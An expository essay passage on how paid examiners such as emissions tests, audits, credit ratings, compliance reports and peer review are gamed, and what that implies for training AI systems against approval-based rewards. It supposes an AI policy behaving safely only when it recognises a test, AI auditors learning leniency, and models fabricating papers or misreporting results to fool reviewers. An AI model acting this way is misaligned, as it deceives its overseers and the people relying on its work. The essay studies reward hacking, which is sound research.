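The US emissions test for cars followed a fixed procedure that set the car's speed and how long the engine ran, among other things, so software could recognise when a car was being tested. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels did this and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

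The cars would have passed every repeat of the test. The laboratory accurately measured their emissions during the test, but the regulators needed to know what the cars emitted on the road.

Outsiders exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels. One of the two Volkswagens tested exceeded the standard by 15 to 35 times on the road and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

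The road tests didn't reveal the cause. According to the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's results prompted CARB and the EPA to investigate. The agencies demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015. By then the company had been selling some of the affected models for years.

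### What a policy could influence

Claims about what a model would learn if its reward were a product regulator's approval are inferences from these cases and from the training experiments described earlier.

If a model that helped choose the outcomes measured in drug trials were rewarded for approvals, training would favour outcomes that a drug can change quickly, whether or not patients live longer. The model could choose such outcomes without falsifying anything. The FDA would resist to some extent, since it prefers direct measures of benefit and asks companies to discuss their plans early. But a simulated regulator trained on past cancer approvals might encourage the model to choose them. Trials without a comparison group supported 13 per cent of those approvals in 2006 to 2010 and 37 per cent in 2021 to 2025, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated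 approval in oncology*.

The model could also select the evidence. A useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of success in one trial, but about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 20. The FDA expects to see all the relevant trials, including the failures. Cost is another obstacle, as a single main trial costs $30 million to $150 million by Prasad and Makary's estimate. Cost is a much weaker obstacle for medical software, because a developer can test thousands of versions of a program on stored scans for very little money, then submit the one that happened to score best.

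When the product is itself an AI system, training could also shape how it behaves under test. Volkswagen had to install its software deliberately, but a policy could learn the same pattern without anyone intending it, if the developer rewarded it for passing a recognisable safety test and, the rest of the time, for speed or low cost. The highest-scoring behaviour would then be to act safely during the test and sacrifice safety for speed or low cost elsewhere. If the test were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, a policy that sacrificed safety would sometimes do so during the test and lose the reward for passing.

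## Financial audits and compliance certificates

A company that needs its accounts audited chooses and pays a private firm, whereas taxpayers and drug companies cannot pick a different authority if they expect a refusal. Credit ratings, security certificates and many environmental checks work the same way as financial audits. An examiner who refuses too often may lose clients, and so also has a reason to favour acceptance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

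### What a financial audit promises

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning any error or fraud important enough to affect an investor's decisions. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which US standards describe as high but not absolute. Auditors cannot check every transaction of a large company, so they test samples and look harder at large or risky items. They might confirm a balance with the bank, count the stock in a warehouse or trace a sale to a delivery note.

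Suppose 1 per cent of a company's 10,000 invoices are false and the auditor checks 60 at random. The auditor has a 55 per cent chance of finding no false invoices. If 5 per cent of the invoices are false, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Both figures assume the auditor recognises a false invoice on sight. A convincing forgery could get through however many invoices the auditor checked.

Many listed US companies also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, which are procedures such as requiring a second employee to approve each payment.

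### How often inspectors find fault with audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23 per cent of those audits, down from 38 per cent in 2024, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

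| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| All six large US firms in global networks | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) make up about 80 per cent of the value of the US stock market. The share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found faults ranged from 5 per cent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 13 per cent at KPMG. It was 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the two other large firms (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). Audits of brokerage firms did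 much worse, with faults in 66 per cent of those selected for inspection in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

A serious deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence, though the accounts may still be right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in three of 64 audits. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue, and had tested too small a sample of revenue from one business unit. The inspectors did not identify an incorrect opinion in any of the 64.

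Inspectors would often have been unable to tell whether the accounts were accurate. They see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so an auditor who had collected plenty of forged evidence could pass the inspection. The deficiency rate is therefore not a false-acceptance rate, since it includes audits of accurate accounts and can miss audits of false ones.

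It also doesn't describe the average audit. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they looked risky, 12 at random and four to examine particular topics. All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risky group, so inspectors found none among the 24 chosen at random over those two years. That is encouraging but far from conclusive. If one in ten of the firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about 8 per cent of the time. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from the auditors' trade body, also warns against using the results to rank firms.

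### A better audit or a softer inspector

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether the Big Four improved as quickly as their inspection results suggest. If earlier trends had continued, their deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025 instead of 8 per cent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025. The post estimates the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000.

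Politics could explain some of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can privately challenge draft findings, and the post suggests that the board may have removed some findings at their request. The post notes that the four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date, but it calls this explanation speculative. The PCAOB was also punishing fewer auditors, and its fines fell by half in 2025 to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

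Smaller US firms also improved sharply, which is evidence against special treatment for the Big Four, but the same pattern would appear if inspectors had become more lenient with everyone. Non-US firms in global networks did slightly worse, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a rise in such problems in a 2025 survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions. The published figures don't show whether American audits got better. If a developer rewarded an AI auditor for passing inspection, its reward would rise whether its audits had improved or inspectors had become more lenient.

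### How much fraud nobody finds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited roughly a fifth of large listed US companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems in the old accounts. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were also looking for problems.

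Dyck and colleagues compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others. They counted only fraud that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. Suppose a share $F$ of companies in both groups had committed fraud. If the chance of exposure was $d$ at ordinary companies and $d'$ at Andersen's former clients, then the ratio of the two exposure rates is

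$$\frac{F \times d}{F \times d'} = \frac{d}{d'} \geq d$$

The inequality holds because $d'$ cannot exceed 1. For example, if fraud came to light at 1 per cent of ordinary companies and 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, the chance that fraud at an ordinary company is exposed would be at most a third. It would be lower still if some fraud at Andersen's former clients also went undetected.

The ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 depending on how the researchers measured misconduct. Their best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two thirds of frauds go undetected. They estimated that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. A larger share, 41 per cent, misrepresent their financial reports, excluding clerical errors.

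These frauds are allegations, because companies nearly always settle before a court rules on intent to deceive. The researchers tried to remove weak cases by excluding dismissed lawsuits and, for their main measure, settlements below $3 million. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies support this, finding that Andersen's clients restated their accounts about as often as similar companies. However, lawyers may have brought weaker cases against companies already under suspicion. That would make the estimate of hidden fraud too high, although Dyck and colleagues present it as a minimum.

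Auditors probably miss more than two thirds of frauds when they sign. Many frauds that later came to light had already passed at least one audit, and someone other than the auditor often exposed them. However, the broadest measure of fraud also includes wrongdoing that an auditor would not normally look for, such as the auction house Sotheby's failure to tell investors that it was fixing prices.

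### Changing who pays the auditor

These figures don't show how much the method of payment matters, because the companies all chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested this directly in Gujarat, India, where they could compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules look strict. Auditors must renew their certification with the board every two years, an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off anyone who files a false report.

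But the plants hired and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking the measurements properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

The researchers assigned roughly half of 473 plants at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system:

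- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 per cent of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

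Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. If plants had been cutting pollution just enough to comply, to save money, the engineers should have found the same cluster. The auditors had apparently picked figures that would pass without attracting attention. Training that penalises an AI policy only above some threshold could similarly favour behaviour that stays just below it.

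The pattern held across eight air and water pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Judging by the engineers' readings, auditors under the old system passed at least 65 per cent of violations (29 percentage points out of 44). Under the new system the figure was about 14 per cent. Emissions vary from day to day, and plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so some of the gap between the auditors' and engineers' readings may reflect real differences between the two visits. But plants under both systems had that warning, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap was four fifths smaller under the new one.

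Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining it. These firms already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when their income no longer depended on the plant's approval.

Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

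The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants only slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to improve, even when reports were honest.

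Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

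AI auditors could face the same two systems. If a developer rewarded a model whenever a client renewed its contract, training would favour the leniency that the old system encouraged, whereas rewarding agreement with random re-measurements would favour accuracy. This is an inference from human auditors, but it doesn't depend on the model understanding the conflict of interest.

### Credit ratings and a test that issuers could run

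Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided these claims into layers, with the bottom layer taking the first losses. They paid rating agencies to grade each layer, and a triple-A grade on the top layer attracted investors who would not buy anything riskier. Banks also bundled layers from many deals into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided those into layers again.

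Issuers knew in advance much of how agencies would rate their deals. Agencies published their methods, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave issuers the software it used to assess CDOs. A bank could test different mixtures of assets until it found one that let it sell as much of the deal as possible with a top rating. This is close to training against a simulated examiner, except that the bank had the examiner's own software.

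Suppose a model uses only the average credit score of the borrowers. A pool where everyone scores 640 gets the same result as one where half score 580 and half score 700. The second pool will usually lose more, because defaults rise steeply as scores fall. In *The Big Short* (2010), the journalist Michael Lewis describes issuers mixing borrowers this way to reach the average they needed.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. But a downgrade does not always lead to a loss, and the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that triple-A mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by the end of 2013. Their data did not cover CDOs, which had much heavier losses.

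Bad forecasting could explain much of this without any gaming. Suppose a security consists of two loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.25 per cent. If the same fall in house prices would cause both defaults, the chance is 5 per cent, or 20 times as high. Agencies had little experience of nationwide falls in house prices, and CDOs multiplied the effect because they combined layers all exposed to the same fall.

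Other evidence points to the agencies' commercial interests. John Griffin and Dragon Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's monitoring team judged CDOs more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Griffin and Tang later examined 916 CDOs and found that an agency had often allowed a larger triple-A layer than its own main model supported. In those cases the issuer benefited because the agency was willing to override its model, so a better model alone would not have helped. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and several states. It acknowledged that its relationships with issuers had influenced decisions about updating its CDO model.

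A forecasting error best explains why so many ratings failed at once, while gaming and leniency help explain why some deals did much worse than others with the same grade. The causes are hard to separate because even an honest mistake in the model gave issuers an incentive to fill their deals with assets whose risk it underestimated.

### Certificates and the evidence behind them

Companies also pay outside examiners to certify how they manage risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards, and separate certification bodies issue the certificates. A certificate under ISO 27001, the information security standard, attests that a company's system for identifying and managing security risks meets the standard, but the company can still be hacked. Similarly, a factory certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, has an approved way of managing its environmental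 effects, but the standard sets no emission limits of its own.

A SOC 2 report, which American software companies often need to win business customers, is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. It covers controls that protect customers' data, such as regularly reviewing which employees can open which files. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of these controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

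Much compliance evidence consists of records and screenshots, which companies now buy software to collect. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused one supplier, Delve, of undermining the independent check that gives a SOC 2 report its value. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes claims that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews or incident-response tests. If the claims are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect actual testing.

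Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also denies supplying ready-made evidence and says the material was standard templates.

Whatever happened at Delve, training a model to pass these audits would reward it for producing records of access reviews, whether or not anyone had carried them out. An auditor who read only those records could not tell whether the reviews had happened. Taking logs directly from the company's systems would be a stronger check, much as the engineers in Gujarat took their own samples instead of rereading the auditors' reports.

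## Peer review

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge a paper before they publish it. A few reviewers, often three to five at a large conference, read the manuscript and make a recommendation, and an editor or senior researcher decides. Journals and conferences want work that is new and important as well as sound, so they can properly reject a sound paper that is minor. They make a false acceptance when they publish a false result.

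### What reviewers check

Reviewers mostly assess the manuscript. They ask whether the method could answer the question, whether the comparisons are fair and whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers. They seldom rerun the code or inspect the raw data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, encourages authors to submit code for its 2027 meeting but does not require reviewers to look at it.

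Reviewers usually don't repeat the study they are reviewing, partly because doing so could take months. If a paper reports that a program classified 91 per cent of images correctly, the reviewer usually has to take the authors' word for it.

### When a second committee decides

In the NeurIPS experiment mentioned earlier, neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of them. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compare this with the 35.1 per cent expected if both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate.

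Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, these disagreements affected a large share of the accepted ones. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9 per cent of the time. Stricter selection would have made the outcome more arbitrary. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but both chose only three of the same papers.

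Most of these disagreements seem to have been about merit. The conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers for such a flaw after one committee had accepted them, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Those four are the experiment's clearest false acceptances, although both committees may have missed flaws in other papers.

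### Planted errors

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, measured what reviewers miss. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers during the study had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

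If three reviewers each found 29 per cent of the major errors independently, together they would find 64 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same problems. In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

A journal can reject a bad paper even if its reviewers miss some of the errors, and most reviewers in the trial did recommend rejection. But those who didn't had found fewer errors. Fewer than 40 per cent of them noticed the biased assignment, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection.

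### Errors in accepted papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 accepted machine learning papers. GPT-5 found an average of 4.7 per paper. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when GPT-5 read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase.

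The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83 per cent. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. If those rates hold for all the papers, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 31 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 24 per cent of the ICLR ones. One ICLR paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100. These figures cover only accepted papers, so they don't show how many flawed papers the reviewers rejected.

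### Invented citations

Language models sometimes make up references, and authors don't always check them. Invented references are easier to count than most errors because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match, for example because an author garbled the title. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

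A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, examined 2.5 million biomedical articles published since January 2023. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Invented references appeared in one article in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

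Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of its scale differ widely. For August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, twice what the Lancet audit found in its open-access collection over three years. Their method may count real works as invented when the databases don't cover them. The Lancet audit counted only references that its software classed as fabricated, so it may have missed many. The evidence for the increase is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular total.

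Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before review) with their published versions. Of the invented references in the preprints, 85.3 per cent remained after publication. That figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it may overstate the share of invented references that gets past journals.

Leading AI conferences have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations that the company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One citation gave its author's name as "Firstname Lastname". *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found more than 100 papers with invented citations in the main proceedings and a companion volume of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology.

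An invented citation doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but reviewers who don't spend about a minute looking up a reference are unlikely to have done checks that take a day. Software can look up references instead, and ICLR (2026) describes automated screening as part of its response to invented ones. If that screening works, an AI model rewarded for acceptance would learn to cite real papers, though not necessarily ones that support its claims.

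### Papers written by AI

The AI Scientist is a system that uses language models to propose a research idea, write and run the code, plot the results and write the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a test in which the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, as planned, so the organisers never made a final decision on it.

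The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. If each of the three papers had an independent 70 per cent chance, at least one would be accepted 97 per cent of the time. The workshop also welcomed negative results, and the accepted paper reported one.

People also did some of the selecting. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team gave the system a broad topic, chose the three papers they thought were best, and submitted them unedited. Lu and colleagues add that the team had kept only the most promising outputs at each earlier stage. Without that filtering, a smaller share of the system's papers would probably have passed.

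In its own review, the team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The system's common faults included underdeveloped ideas, code that did not correctly implement the main idea, duplicated figures and wrong citations. In one case it credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a work from 2016. But the team thought one paper was good enough for a workshop, so the favourable scores were not clearly a mistake.

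In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI coding agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 per paper. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59).

The average score for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85 points when AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, although the change of reviewers may explain some of the fall. The researchers found that reported results did not match the experimental output in 5 per cent of papers by Codex, 31 per cent by Claude Code and 77 per cent by Kimi Code. They judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who sees only the manuscript would still struggle to detect a number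 that doesn't match the output.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested automated reviewers on fabricated research. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics without running any experiments, making up the data and using one or more of five techniques to make unsupported claims look convincing. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored each paper.

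The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two thresholds for the average score. The stricter one, 7, came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 per cent. The looser one, 6.67, was the lowest at which passing papers had an estimated 50 per cent chance of acceptance by human reviewers.

Depending on the technique, 32 to 67 per cent of the fabricated papers passed the stricter threshold, and 49 to 82 per cent passed the looser one. Fabricated papers therefore did about as well as the average real submission or better. If sound papers passed the stricter threshold at the same rate as submissions in general, $J$ would be about −0.35 for the most successful technique, and training against these reviewers would favour fabrication.

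At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52 per cent of the papers, depending on the technique. But o3, which raised most of the concerns, still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers it had doubts about. For o4-mini the share was as high as 100 per cent, though this figure is based on only a few papers because o4-mini rarely raised concerns.

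Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication increased both warnings and acceptances. In a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one warning rose from 57 to 86 per cent. The share that passed the stricter threshold rose from 28 to 44 per cent, though some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers. With these instructions, o3 flagged 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also 45 per cent of the real ones, and the other two models did no better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the warning.

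The experiment involved no human reviewers, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. But GPT-5 knew nothing about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. A model trained on their verdicts would probably have had even more papers accepted.

### A simulated reviewer as the reward

Conferences take months to decide, so a developer who wanted to train a research model on acceptance would probably use an automated reviewer. The usual way to test one is to compare its verdicts with past conference decisions. The table shows the results of this test for two automated reviewers, and how closely one NeurIPS committee's decisions matched another's.

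| Reviewer | Standard | Accepts of the papers the venue accepted | Accepts of the papers the venue rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 0.31 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 0.31 |
| Reviewer tested by Zhang and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | 76% | 52% | 0.24 |

The first two rows come from Lu and colleagues, whose figures for the human committee exclude withdrawn papers. The third comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their reviewer on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers. The reviewer gives scores and comments but no verdict, so they read each review and labelled it an acceptance or a rejection. With samples of that size, a $J$ of 0.24 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.37.

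The AI Scientist's reviewer has the same $J$ as the human committee, and Lu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable. But the human committee mostly errs by rejecting papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepts half of the papers that ICLR rejected. In the programming experiment described earlier, a verifier that accepted wrong work did more damage than one that rejected correct work, even though both had a $J$ of 0.3.

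These values measure agreement with a venue, and the venue also makes mistakes. If an automated reviewer accepts a good paper that ICLR wrongly rejected, the comparison counts that as an error. Suppose that every paper is either good or bad, and that the venue and the automated reviewer make independent mistakes. Then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = J_{\text{true}} \times \big[P(\text{good} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{good} \mid \text{rejected})\big]$$

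where "accepted" and "rejected" refer to the venue's decision. The bracket equals 1 only if the venue never errs. It can be estimated from the NeurIPS experiment by assuming that the share of good papers equals the acceptance rate. Each committee's true $J$ then equals the bracket, so both are the square root of 0.31, or about 0.56. Even a perfect judge would score only 0.56 against such a committee, and a measured $J$ of 0.24 would correspond to a true value of about 0.43.

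That correction probably overstates the automated reviewer's accuracy, because automated and human reviewers are likely to share some mistakes. If both favour confident writing, for example, they will sometimes agree because they have made the same mistake. The calculation also treats "good" as a single quality, although a conference's decision depends on both soundness and importance.

Some developers train reviewers directly on human judgements. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, rewarded a model for predicting the average rating that human reviewers had given a paper:

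$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the human average, $\hat{s}$ is the model's rating and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two diverge. When the researchers used this reward without first teaching the model to write reviews, its ratings collapsed to around 6. Many of the human averages lay between 5 and 6, so the model could earn a reasonable reward without distinguishing between papers. Even with that initial training, rewarding only accurate ratings produced generic reviews, so the researchers added a second model to judge the quality of the reviews.

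*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewer programs that rewrite their own code. The procedure favours versions that better predict whether a paper was accepted.

Neither training signal depends directly on whether a paper's results are true. If human reviewers accepted papers without noticing their invented citations, a model trained on those decisions gets no training signal to penalise such citations. A policy trained against that model could learn to exploit whatever most reviewers overlook.

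Lu and colleagues made a milder use of their reviewer, comparing versions of the AI Scientist. Scores rose with newer language models and more computing time. The papers may well have improved, but the reviewer accepts half of the papers that ICLR rejected, so some of the gain could come from features that raise scores without making the papers better.

### More papers for the same reviewers

ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026, according to Bianchi and colleagues. If each paper needs four two-hour reviews, the total reviewing time has grown from about 8,000 hours to 157,000. A paper that an AI agent produced for $9 would take up eight hours of expert time. If the number of capable reviewers grows more slowly than the number of papers, each paper gets less attention, and the false-acceptance rate is likely to rise.

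Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. If it had an independent 15 per cent chance at each new conference, as in the NeurIPS experiment, five more attempts would give it about a 55 per cent chance of acceptance. The chance would be lower for a hopeless paper and higher for a borderline one. Human authors lose months with each attempt, which discourages some of them, but an automated system could revise and resubmit hundreds of papers with little extra work.

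Conferences have responded by limiting submissions and requiring authors to review. ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions, and anyone with three or more must review at least six papers. Each author may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review, a limit ICLR set because it says such papers account for much of the recent growth. ICLR publishes authors' names after review, even on rejected papers. ICML, another large machine learning conference, required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each 2026 submission and warned that it might reject all papers by reviewers who neglected their duties.

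These rules discourage careless submissions by putting authors' reputations at risk and requiring them to spend time reviewing. They do less to establish whether a result is true. An author who signs a paper and reviews six others may still have submitted wrong data.

Compulsory reviewing also encourages busy authors to let AI write their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the senior researchers in charge which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. If many reviewers rely on the same model, a paper that fools one of them will probably fool the others. Adding reviewers would then give little protection, and an error that used to depend on who happened to review the paper could become exploitable.

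### A simulation of collusion and sabotage

When authors must review, they judge papers that compete with their own. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explored the consequences by simulating 6,660 conferences set up to resemble NeurIPS and ICLR. The simulated researchers could collude by giving an ally's paper the top score, or sabotage a competitor's paper by marking it down. When everyone was honest, a second committee changed 27 per cent of decisions, close to the 23 per cent at the real NeurIPS.

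How much collusion paid depended mainly on how the conference assigned reviewers. Suppose each paper gets $R$ reviewers, drawn at random from the $A-1$ people in the pool other than its author, and the author has $m$ allies among them. The expected number of allies reviewing the paper is

$$E = \frac{Rm}{A-1}$$

With four reviewers, 19 allies and a pool of 10,000, $E$ is 0.0076, so the paper has less than a 1 per cent chance of being reviewed by an ally. In the simulation, collusion got 0.24 per cent of such a group's papers accepted.

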